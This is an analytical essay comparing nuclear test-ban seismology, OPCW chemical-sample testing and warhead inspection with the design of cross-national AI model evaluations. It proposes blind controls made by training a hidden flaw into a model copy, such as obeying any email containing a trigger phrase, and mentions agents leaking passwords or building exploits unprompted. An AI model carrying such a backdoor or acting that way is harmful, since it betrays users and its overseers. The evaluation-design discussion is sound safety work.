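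The two formulas show how much this choice could matter. The last column below corrects for half the difference between them. (The constants the US government used are classified, so these are not its actual estimates. Yields are in kilotons, and the estimates are rounded to the nearest 5.)

| True yield at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with half the correction |
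|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.72 | 170 | 90 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 320 | 180 |
| 150 | 6.08 | 465 | 265 |

Because the panel applied only half the correction, legal tests near the limit, such as one of 100 kilotons, looked like violations. That choice was prudent for an agency whose worst failure would be to miss Soviet cheating, but it was a poor basis for accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the limit.

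The evidence favoured a larger correction, though its opponents could reasonably object that nobody in Washington could be certain of the exact figure without a Soviet test of known yield. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any assumption about this bias "at best an educated guess", but that was also true of half a correction. Some seismic waves travel near the surface and largely miss the hot rock under Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the study that van der Vink directed, reported that when seismologists compared P waves with these surface waves at the two sites, the P waves from Nevada were too weak by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. That is close to the difference of 0.4 between the two formulas at 150 kilotons.

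The American government was divided. Gordon (1986) reported that the CIA had concluded that earlier American estimates of Soviet yields were too high, and had adopted a method that produced lower ones. The White House continued to allege "likely" violations.

### What the uncertainty meant

Even with the right correction, each estimate had a random error. Officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300.

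This description of the opportunity for cheating was misleading. A country that tested at 300 kilotons would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of getting an estimate of 150 or less. If the errors were independent, two such tests would both look legal only about once in 1,600 attempts. With luck, random error can hide one violation, but not a series of them. A wrong correction for the rock is more dangerous because it pushes every estimate in the same direction, so more of the same data does not remove the error.

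Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining different kinds of waves. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K / √Z).

Combining three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, but officials continued to quote a factor of two.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About the same number of American tests exceeded the limit when analysts applied the same method. A group led by the seismologist Lynn Sykes estimated the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 at 140 to 176 kilotons from P waves alone, with an average of 153. Adding surface-wave data where available lowered the highest estimate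 to 161 and the average to 150. These estimates are what one would expect from a country testing right up to the limit.

The accusers also pointed out that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site had grown about two years after the treaty, which could mean that the Soviet Union had first obeyed the limit and then broken it. But the increase could also mean that the Soviet military had moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site.

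By June 1988, the official case depended partly on the mistake of treating an inability to verify Soviet compliance as evidence of a violation. The director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

University scientists, not US government employees, were the first to put Western instruments near the Soviet test site. In May 1986, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to monitor both countries' sites. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes how the scientists set up the first of three stations in Kazakhstan on 9 July. The plan called for three matching stations near the Nevada site, with Soviet and American staff running all six together.

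At first the stations had no nuclear tests to record, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. The scientists still collected useful data on background noise and on how well waves travelled through the region. In September 1987, the two sides set off three chemical explosions of known size. These blasts showed that rock is not the only source of error. Khalturin and colleagues list magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1 for two charges of 9 tons, but only 2.7 for a charge of 20 tons that blew out of the ground. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, a magnitude of 2.7 implies a charge of less than 5 tons.

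Explosions this small could not settle an argument about 150 kilotons. The project's main value was showing that Moscow would accept foreign seismometers near its most sensitive site. Some members of Congress then proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, and an administration witness criticised seismologists for having "no hard data" on Soviet explosions.

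### The quarrel over CORRTEX

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, which shows how fast the shock wave is expanding. A larger bomb produces a faster wave. The administration said the method would measure yields above 50 kilotons to within a factor of 1.3.

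CORRTEX also infers yield from the motion of rock, although officials called it a direct measurement. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable would change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50. The estimate also depends on the time window from which analysts take their data. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, the average estimate was 110 kilotons with a window of 4.5 milliseconds and 60 with a window of 3.7 milliseconds. Analysts knew which window to use because they had experience with that kind of rock. The claimed accuracy came from four trials in Nevada, and officials often failed to mention that it applied only to the kinds of rock in which the United States had already tested.

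The New York Times reported in December 1986 that government experts disagreed sharply about the method. Its critics also suspected a political motive. CORRTEX works only if the host announces the test and lets foreigners prepare the site, so it cannot detect secret tests, which policing a complete ban would require. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to delay a complete ban saw these limitations as advantages. His account is strong evidence that some officials thought this way, but not that everyone who preferred CORRTEX did.

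The Office of Technology Assessment proposed a sensible way to combine the methods. If the two countries used CORRTEX to measure a few Soviet explosions, seismologists could work out the correct constants for the Soviet site. Seismic estimates would then also be accurate to within a factor of about 1.3, and the foreign teams would no longer be needed at the site. Administration witnesses called the office's study flawed but gave Congress no technical evidence, even after a committee asked for it.

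### The two explosions

In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each used shock-wave instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

The Nevada explosion embarrassed the Americans. According to press reports, two CORRTEX cables gave yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had put the yield at 140 kilotons, using the kind of distant measurement that American officials had called unreliable. The Soviets had plenty of experience with this method. *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site* describes a station at Borovoye, Kazakhstan, that had monitored Nevada continuously since 1960 from 10,000 kilometres away.

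The State Department declared that the American test had complied with the treaty, and it may well have been right. If CORRTEX is accurate to a factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is consistent with a true yield as low as 125. But the same allowance should have applied to Soviet tests with estimated yields slightly above the limit.

In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) estimated the Soviet explosion's yield at 118 kilotons, using four seismic stations within 750 kilometres. Their formula came from Nevada, but it used waves that travel through the Earth's crust and so avoid most of the hot rock below. This single estimate is a weak check, because yield estimates from such waves have an uncertainty factor of 1.74 in Nevada, and the formula may need adjusting for Kazakhstan.

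Comparing the seismic estimates with the on-site measurement would be a better check, but the US government refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion or the yields of five earlier tests that Moscow had disclosed to it. Thomas Cochran of the NRDC testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him Moscow did not object to publication. The former American negotiator said the two sides had never agreed to release the data. Most outside scientists therefore lacked the best available reference point, which Washington could use to correct its own estimates.

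They got a partial substitute in 1989, when Soviet scientists published yields for many past explosions. Ringdal (1989) compared some of these with records from a seismic array in Norway, and van der Vink and Paine show four explosions for which the two agree within a factor of 1.3. This agreement is not conclusive, because the points would have fallen just as close to a line if Soviet officials had reduced every published yield by the same proportion. Only an explosion whose yield outsiders had measured independently could rule that out. More recent work still supports the Soviet figures. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, found that a new analysis of Semipalatinsk magnitudes fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s very well.

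### The protocol of 1990

In February 1990, the Bush administration's report to Congress dropped the accusation of "likely" Soviet violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. The experiment probably contributed to the change, but it was not the only cause. The CIA had already lowered its estimates, the Soviet Union had published its yields, and the Cold War was ending.

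In June, the two countries signed a new verification protocol to the treaty. It combined the rival methods. When one side planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other had the right to measure the shock wave on site and to record the test at designated seismic stations in the testing country. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September 1990. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test a month later, so the protocol came too late to serve much of its purpose.

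### What a shared reference could do for AI testing

The episode suggests that rival AI evaluators should first measure the same thing. American officials and their critics argued for more than a decade about the correction for Soviet rock, and more seismograms from explosions of unknown size could not settle the argument. Measuring one explosion with both seismometers and CORRTEX could expose a large error in the seismic estimates, even if CORRTEX was imperfect. In the table above, applying only half the correction overstates yields by nearly 80%, far more than CORRTEX's claimed error of 30%. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could use a downloaded model as the same kind of shared reference. They should also publish the results, so that scientists in other countries can correct their own measurements.

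An important limit of the comparison is that yield is a single physical quantity and AI capability is not. Seismic waves, a crushed cable and chemical analysis of the debris should all give the same yield. But two laboratories could agree on every AI score and still disagree about how far China is behind, because they weight hacking and mathematics differently, as CAISI's critics did over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

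A correction may also go out of date sooner in AI. The rock under Semipalatinsk stayed the same from one test to the next, and even there seismologists warned that a calibration might hold only for the area around the explosion. A prompt or scaffold that gets the best performance from one model may work poorly with its successor, so AI evaluators would have to repeat the comparison as models change.

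## How chemical weapons samples are tested in several countries

The Joint Verification Experiment was a one-off arrangement between two governments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, has a permanent system for a similar problem. It implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons. When a sample may contain a banned chemical, the OPCW can send portions to laboratories in several countries and compare their findings. Its network includes laboratories in the United States, Britain, Russia, China and Iran.

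### From the site to the laboratory

The convention's Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, sets the basic rules. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*, describes the later steps as the head of a Turkish laboratory that does this work. An inspection that needs outside analysis goes roughly like this:

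1. The inspectors ask for a sample. Staff of the inspected site take it while the inspectors watch, unless the host has agreed that the inspectors may take it themselves. The inspectors seal it and start a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who handles it.
2. They split the sample. A poster from the OPCW's laboratory describes eight portions: one for the inspected state to keep, two for analysis on the spot and five in reserve.
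3. The OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands gives the reserve portions new codes and sends them out together with a blank and a control. The blank is similar material, such as soil, without the suspect chemical. The control contains a chemical that the OPCW has added itself.
4. At least two laboratories that the OPCW has approved, called designated laboratories, analyse everything separately. They have 15 days to report.
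5. The laboratories return whatever is left, and the OPCW compares their findings.

The blank and the control are checks on the laboratory's work. If the laboratory finds the suspect chemical in the blank, its own equipment may be contaminated. If it misses the chemical in the control, nobody should trust a negative result from the real sample. Both checks work best when the laboratory doesn't know which vial is which, so it can't take special care over one of them.

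The annex doesn't require the two laboratories to be in different countries, but the Director-General chooses them and can make sure that they are. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013*, for example, reports that Dutch and German laboratories got matching results from the tissues of one victim.

A second laboratory helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two such laboratories each wrongly report a given chemical once in 100 samples, both will do so on the same sample only once in 10,000. A shared source of error removes much of this protection. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification* (Koester, Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a source nearly misled the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California during an OPCW test. A widely used reference library from NIST matched an unknown substance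 to a particular chemical with 85% probability. The chemists made that chemical to check, and its measurements were different. The library entry was wrong, and any laboratory that relied on it alone could have made the same mistake.

### How laboratories gain and lose their status

A laboratory must pass proficiency tests to join the network and stay in it. In each test, it analyses samples whose contents the organisers know. The organisers add several relevant chemicals at low concentrations, and often something like diesel fuel to make the chemicals harder to find. Member laboratories share the work of running the tests. For the environmental test that OPCW (2026) reported in March, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped grade the answers. Participants then had two weeks to comment on their results and say whether they accepted their grades.

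The table shows the grades from that test and from a biomedical sample test that OPCW (2025) reported the previous August. It leaves out trial participants and the laboratories that helped run the tests.

| Grade | Meaning | Environmental test (7 chemicals) | Biomedical test (4 chemicals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | identified every chemical, with enough evidence | 12 | 22 |
| B | all but one | 8 | 1 |
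| C | more than half | 3 | 0 |
| D | fewer than half | 2 | 0 |
| F | failed, for example by reporting a chemical that was not there | 0 | 1 |

48% of laboratories got full marks in the environmental test, compared with 92% in the biomedical test. The 13 laboratories without full marks in the environmental test missed 28 marks in total, 23 of them for chemicals they had named correctly but not supported with enough data. For example, a Hungarian laboratory named all seven chemicals but didn't get credit for any of them.

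To receive real samples, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. With seven chemicals in each test, it must identify at least 20 of the 21 correctly. A laboratory that identifies each chemical 95% of the time would fail in about 28% of attempts, and one that identifies each 99% of the time would fail in about 2%.

The OPCW punishes laboratories more severely for false alarms than for missed chemicals. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the test and loses its designation, while one that misses too many can keep its designation while suspended (Blum and Mamidanna, *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2014). This makes sense because the OPCW's findings can lead one country to accuse another of a crime.

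The laboratories' grades do not seem to follow alliances. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them suspended. Judging by their grades, the four suspended laboratories were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories had received only As since 2023, while one British and one American laboratory had each received a B.

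### The Salisbury poisoning

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia fell ill in Salisbury, England, as did Nicholas Bailey, a police officer. Britain said the cause was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia. Russia denied involvement.

Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the chemical. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes a team's work in Britain from 21 to 23 March. The team took blood from the three patients, after checking their identities against official photographs, and collected samples from places that might still be contaminated. It also obtained portions of samples that the British authorities had taken earlier. The team needed fresh samples because Britain was the accuser and could have tampered with its own.

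Two designated laboratories analysed the biomedical samples and two analysed the environmental ones, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a commentary on the case. The laboratories found the chemical that Britain had identified, in a very pure form. The OPCW left the chemical's name out of the public summary, but member states could read it in the classified report.

The laboratories only identified the chemical. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Nebenzia (2018), was right to say in *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative* that the report did not say who had made it. He also argued, less convincingly, that because a laboratory needs a specimen of the agent for comparison, any suitably equipped laboratory, such as Britain's at Porton Down, could have produced it. Chemists do need a specimen, as the Livermore case shows, but they routinely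 make small amounts for this purpose, and the ability to do so is no evidence that a laboratory supplied the poison.

### The dispute over BZ

On 14 April, two days after the OPCW published its summary, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Moscow had confidential findings from one of the four laboratories, at Spiez in Switzerland. According to Lavrov, the Swiss had also found BZ and a chemical used to make it. BZ disorients people for days, and the United States once developed it as a weapon. TASS reported that Lavrov argued BZ fitted the patients' symptoms better and asked why the OPCW had left it out.

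The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied four days later in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The chemical was 3Q, a precursor of BZ, and the OPCW itself had put it in the control sample. Two laboratories had found and reported it, as they should have. Üzümcü said that 3Q had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury, and that the laboratories had identified no other chemical in those samples.

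The OPCW's explanation is much more likely. Control samples are a normal part of the procedure, and two laboratories that received the same control should find the same chemical in it. Russia's objections were also hard to reconcile with each other. Lavrov pointed to BZ, while Nebenzia suggested that someone had injected the nerve agent into a patient shortly before the team took blood.

But outsiders could not check the OPCW's account of what was in the control. The organisation does not give member states the laboratories' full reports, because it wants to keep the laboratories' identities secret. Spiez said its contract prevented it from confirming or denying anything. This secrecy protects laboratories from pressure, but in this case Spiez's name reached the news anyway, and the secrecy prevented chemists elsewhere from settling the question. The OPCW could perhaps have released the data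 on the control with the laboratories' names removed.

The Russian delegation rejected the explanation, according to Interfax's *Russia to keep working with OPCW to clarify presence of BZ agent*.

### Who was persuaded

Russia had proposed a joint investigation with Britain, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council voted on the proposal on 4 April. Six members supported it, 15 opposed it and 17 abstained, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW*. Two more were absent and one could not vote. A source told Reuters that China, Iran, Algeria, Sudan and Azerbaijan sided with Russia, while the United States and European members voted against (*Russia Fails to Muster Support for Joint Inquiry Into England Spy Poisoning*, The Moscow Times, 2018).

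The British government said that the international community had "once again stood with Britain". That overstated its support, since more members abstained than voted with Britain. India abstained, according to The Wire's *India Opts to Be Neutral as UK and Russia Continue to Spar*. The vote took place eight days before the OPCW published its findings, so it doesn't show how many governments believed them.

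The procedure gave these governments a way to check Britain's claim without trusting Britain. The Swiss foreign ministry, for instance, had said in March that it would wait for the results of the investigations before drawing conclusions. Such a government could rely on samples that the OPCW had collected and four laboratories had analysed under rules agreed long before the poisoning. There is less evidence on how many undecided governments changed their minds.

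The procedure did not persuade Russia. Nebenzia said Moscow would not accept any investigation unless it had access to all the material, including full laboratory reports, and Russian experts took part directly in every step. The demand for the reports was reasonable, but participation was harder to grant because a suspect involved in every step could obstruct any of them.

The convention gives the inspected state the right to watch and to keep part of each sample. The Salisbury samples came from Britain, so Russia, the accused state, had none to analyse. Russian chemists could have analysed them. In the 2025 biomedical test, two Russian laboratories correctly identified two other Novichok agents and their breakdown products. Russia might still have rejected a result that its own laboratory confirmed, but that would have been harder to explain.

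### What carries over to AI

An organiser of AI tests could send the same open-weight model to laboratories in Washington, Beijing and Singapore. This would be easier than dividing a chemical sample, because a model file can be copied perfectly and testing does not use it up. Each laboratory could check its copy by calculating a hash, a short code derived from the whole file. In practice, even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so matching hashes show that everyone has the same model. The developer also has a copy, so unlike Russia in 2018, a company like Z.ai could repeat a test that made its model look bad, if the questions were available.

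The hash can't show that the laboratories ran the model the same way, and allied institutes have already got quite different scores from the same model because they prompted it differently. The hash also doesn't help with closed models, since outsiders have no file to check.

Blind controls would need more work. The organiser could train a hidden flaw into one copy of a model, such as obeying any email that contains a certain phrase. This copy would be the control, and an otherwise similar copy without the flaw would be the blank. If a laboratory missed the flaw in the control or reported it in the blank, its verdicts on real models would deserve less trust. Keeping the test blind is the difficult part, because an expert can recognise a well-known model from the structure of its files. The control and the blank should therefore come from the same original model as the one under test.

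The organiser could also prevent a dispute like the one over BZ. Before the test, it could write a document listing which copies are controls and what is wrong with them, add random text so that nobody can guess the contents, and publish the document's hash. After the test it would release the document, and anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that the organiser had not invented the control to explain away an awkward result.

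Regular proficiency tests would suit AI evaluators at least as well as they suit chemists, because AI evaluation methods go out of date faster. The OPCW gives laboratories no credit for a correct answer without evidence, and those grading AI evaluators should do the same. The evidence would be the logs of what the model did.

The biggest obstacle for AI evaluators is deciding what to look for. Chemists don't have a complete list either. The convention bans whole classes of chemicals, and sarin's class alone has hundreds of members, as Koester and colleagues point out. The Salisbury agent was missing from the OPCW's database until Üzümcü proposed adding it. But a Russian and an American chemist who know a molecule's structure can agree on whether it belongs to a listed class. AI evaluators have no similar rule for deciding whether it is a flaw when a model builds working exploits without being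 told why, as GLM-5.2 does, or repeats its government's position on Taiwan. The first proficiency tests would have to use flaws that either happen or don't, such as an agent sending a password to an attacker.

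## Inspecting warheads without revealing their design, and the same problem in AI testing

Laboratories can compare samples only if the owner will provide one. No nuclear power will give a rival a piece of a warhead, or even a detailed measurement of one, because either would reveal the design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, which limits what they can show international inspectors. But inspectors who can't look inside a container can't tell a warhead from a lump of lead, so a country could hand over fakes in place of the warheads it had promised to dismantle.

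Both sides also have reason to distrust the measuring instrument. If the inspector brings it, the weapon's owner (the host) will worry that it secretly records the design. If the host supplies it, the inspector will worry that it shows a pass no matter what is in the container. A government that wants to test a rival's closed AI model faces much the same problem, and engineers have borrowed some of the solutions from warhead inspection.

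### Red lights and green lights

The usual solution for warheads is an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, defines the two separate assurances this equipment needs. The host must certify it, making sure that it leaks no secrets, and the inspector must authenticate it, making sure that the reading is genuine. These aims conflict because inspectors gain confidence by seeing more data and hosts by showing less.

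The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) recounts that they reduced the inspection to three questions: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum.

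Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), who came from all three parties, describe the design in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. Detectors measure the gamma rays and neutrons from the container, and a computer turns the data into red or green lights. The computer has no hard drive. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, the power cuts out and the data disappear.

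The machine also has an open mode, in which inspectors can check that it works by measuring unclassified plutonium and viewing all the data. A dishonest host might build a machine that works properly only in open mode. The designers therefore separated the controls from the measuring equipment, so that the computer analysing the data receives no signal about which mode is on.

Russian engineers built a complete version, called AVNG, at the weapons laboratory in Sarov and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. The machine was in a secure area, so the Americans sat in a conference room, telephoned the operators and watched each morning's video in the afternoon. To make sure the video was not an old recording, they asked the operators to "smile and wave at the camera" and gave them objects to show in it, such as an airline baggage tag, according to Thron, MacArthur and colleagues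 in *AVNG Authentication Features*.

Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that every test gave the right answer. For example, a 3.5 kg sample of weapons-grade plutonium, above the 2 kg mass threshold, produced three green lights. But the demonstration included only one plutonium measurement in secure mode, on a sample whose contents everyone knew. Errors are most likely at the thresholds. The Russians had also made a 2 kg sample with an isotope mix right at the limit for weapons-grade, but Kondratov and colleagues describe no measurement of it. The host also supplied the machine, the samples and the camera. The Americans had helped to specify the machine and had checked the analysis of the data on the samples, which made cheating harder but not impossible.

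Even when the equipment works as claimed, a host that knows the thresholds knows exactly how much material it can divert undetected, as Glaser and colleagues point out. The owner of the 3.5 kg sample, for example, could remove nearly 1.5 kg and still get three green lights.

### What went wrong

Two earlier American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. The engineers lost a lot of time looking for the cause because the barrier that protected the secrets also hid diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host read error codes, through a link that would prevent it from tampering with the measurement.

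The three parties never settled how to authenticate the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, Mayhew explains, the Americans and Russians would examine it by methods they would not disclose, and might reject it without giving a reason or returning it. The parties agreed that all three should design, build and test the equipment together. But in 2002, the United States and Russia declared the initiative's work complete, and the negotiations needed to put it into practice never took place, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

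American and Russian scientists kept working on AVNG for years afterwards. Luke (2010), of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, concludes in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that adversaries can design an instrument together, though the project took far too long and lost many of its staff. He thinks it succeeded partly because the task was narrow, since everyone had agreed on the three questions at the start. He also expects the host to supply the equipment in any such scheme, because the equipment must meet the safety and security rules of the host's sites.

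Britain and Norway tried a simpler approach. Britain could not share design information with Norway because Norway has no nuclear weapons. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes the battery-powered device they built from ordinary electronic parts, which checks only whether plutonium is weapons-grade. The team wrote the software in two programming languages to learn which version was easier to authenticate. They tested the device on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, then improved its accuracy. The two governments still call it a research tool and say using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

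Even close allies have had trouble rehearsing warhead inspections. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The Norwegians couldn't rule out that the building or the container might be used to fool a detector, so they left without a suitable inspection plan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, friction arose in an American and British exercise at about the same time because the inspectors had not expected to have to justify their authentication checks.

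### A measurement that contains no secret

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a test item matches a reference warhead that both sides accept as real.

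The host and the inspector send neutrons through each item and count how many reach each detector in an array on the other side. Normally, the pattern of counts would form an image of the design. But before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total.

Suppose that number is 5,000 and that, at one position, a real warhead lets 1,800 neutrons through. The host prepares two detectors for that position, each with a starting count of 3,200. The inspector randomly assigns one to the reference warhead and the other to the test item. If the items match, both detectors end near 5,000. Matching items of any design would give the same result, so the inspector learns nothing about this design.

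If the host has removed some plutonium from the test item, 2,300 neutrons get through and the item's detector ends at 5,500. Chance typically moves such a total by about 70, so the difference from 5,000 is obvious. The host could try to hide it by giving one detector a starting count of only 2,700, because 2,700 + 2,300 = 5,000. But if the inspector puts that detector on the reference warhead, the totals are 4,500 and 5,500. The host has a 50% chance of getting away with this once and about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%.

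The inspector can see all the final counts, so this method depends much less on a trustworthy black box. The results in the 2012 and 2014 papers come from computer simulations, though some of the same researchers later tried the method with real neutrons on metal objects. In the 2012 version, the simulated test detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of the plutonium with lead. The method shows only that two objects match, so if the reference warhead is a fake, every identical fake will pass. Inspectors would still need another reason to believe the reference is real, perhaps having chosen it themselves from a deployed missile.

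### Two secrets instead of one

In AI testing, both the developer and the evaluator have secrets to protect. The developer won't hand over the weights of a closed model, which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) estimates cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The evaluator doesn't want the developer to see its held-out questions. Usually the evaluator concedes and sends the questions to the developer's servers under a contract that forbids keeping them.

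The easiest partial solution is for the evaluator to publish a hash of the questions plus some random text before the test, so it can't change the questions unnoticed. CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a published hash would have let it prove that.

An evaluator that hashes each question separately doesn't have to reveal the whole test afterwards. If a test has 400 questions and 20 are faulty, a rival who picks 40 at random to inspect has about an 88% chance of finding at least one faulty question. This takes almost no effort and works for a test of any size, though the evaluator has to replace the questions it reveals. But a hash can't show that the evaluator reported the scores honestly, and it doesn't protect the questions once they reach the developer's computers.

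### Secure hardware

A secure enclave can protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions during the test. It is a part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the score.

The processor shows what software it is running by calculating a hash of the software and signing it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that this step, called remote attestation, is only as reliable as the manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the signed statement ties the score to hashes of the model and the test. Users can then check that the model answering them is the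 one that received the score, which would prevent a developer from submitting one version for testing and selling another. The audit could run only on smaller, compressed models.

A test score reveals very little about a model. A score out of 400 has 401 possible values, which is less than nine bits of information, while the weights of a large model fill many gigabytes. But a malicious test program could copy parts of the weights into its output, so both sides have to read and approve the program before it runs.

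OpenMined, an American nonprofit, tried this process in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. In place of real secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds. Writing and approving the program took the rest, even with everyone on the same call. The enclave slows the processor by less than 5%, so the extra computing time is not the main obstacle. The paper raises two other concerns: the evaluator could see the model's architecture, and a larger model spread over many processors might leak information through the timing of messages between them.

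*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the first trial with real secrets, which took place in August 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit think tank that promotes independent AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

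This is a large step from GPT-2, and it shows that a major company will put a commercial model through such a test. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model in the Gemini range, and the evaluators used sets of prompts, which are much easier to run in an enclave than a simulated attack on a company network with dozens of machines. The test also ran on Google's own cloud, much as Luke expected nuclear hosts to supply the equipment. Enclaves should protect secrets even from the cloud's owner, but researchers have broken earlier ones by studying their timing or disturbing their circuits, and the cloud's owner has the best opportunity to do this.

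Releasing only the score would also bring back the engineers' problem with the plutonium prototypes. In the international network's first exercise, Singapore's mathematics score was six points too low until three teams compared their logs, and nobody could have found the fault from the score alone. AVNG's open mode suggests a partial remedy. The two sides could first run an open-weight model on public questions in the same enclave, with full logs, and compare the score with one obtained elsewhere. They could still miss a fault that affected only the secret model or the secret questions.

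### Cryptographic proofs

A developer could avoid relying on secure hardware by producing a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. This mathematical proof shows that a particular model, identified by a code the developer published beforehand, gave that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's weights.

Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a system called ZKML extended the technique to GPT-2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, while earlier systems could handle only simpler networks. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. ZKML also requires the developer to reveal the model's architecture, though not its weights.

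Even a fast version would solve only half of the problem, because the developer has to run the questions to produce the proof and therefore sees them. Such a proof would show a Chinese institute which version of an American model had answered its questions, but it wouldn't keep a private benchmark like CAISI's PortBench secret from the developer.

### A trusted host, and CAISI's plans

Another option is to give both secrets to a third party. *TRUCE* (2024), which compares ways of keeping benchmarks private, notes that everyone then relies on the third party to keep the model secret and the questions out of its training. This arrangement works for models of any size and lets a person investigate when something goes wrong.

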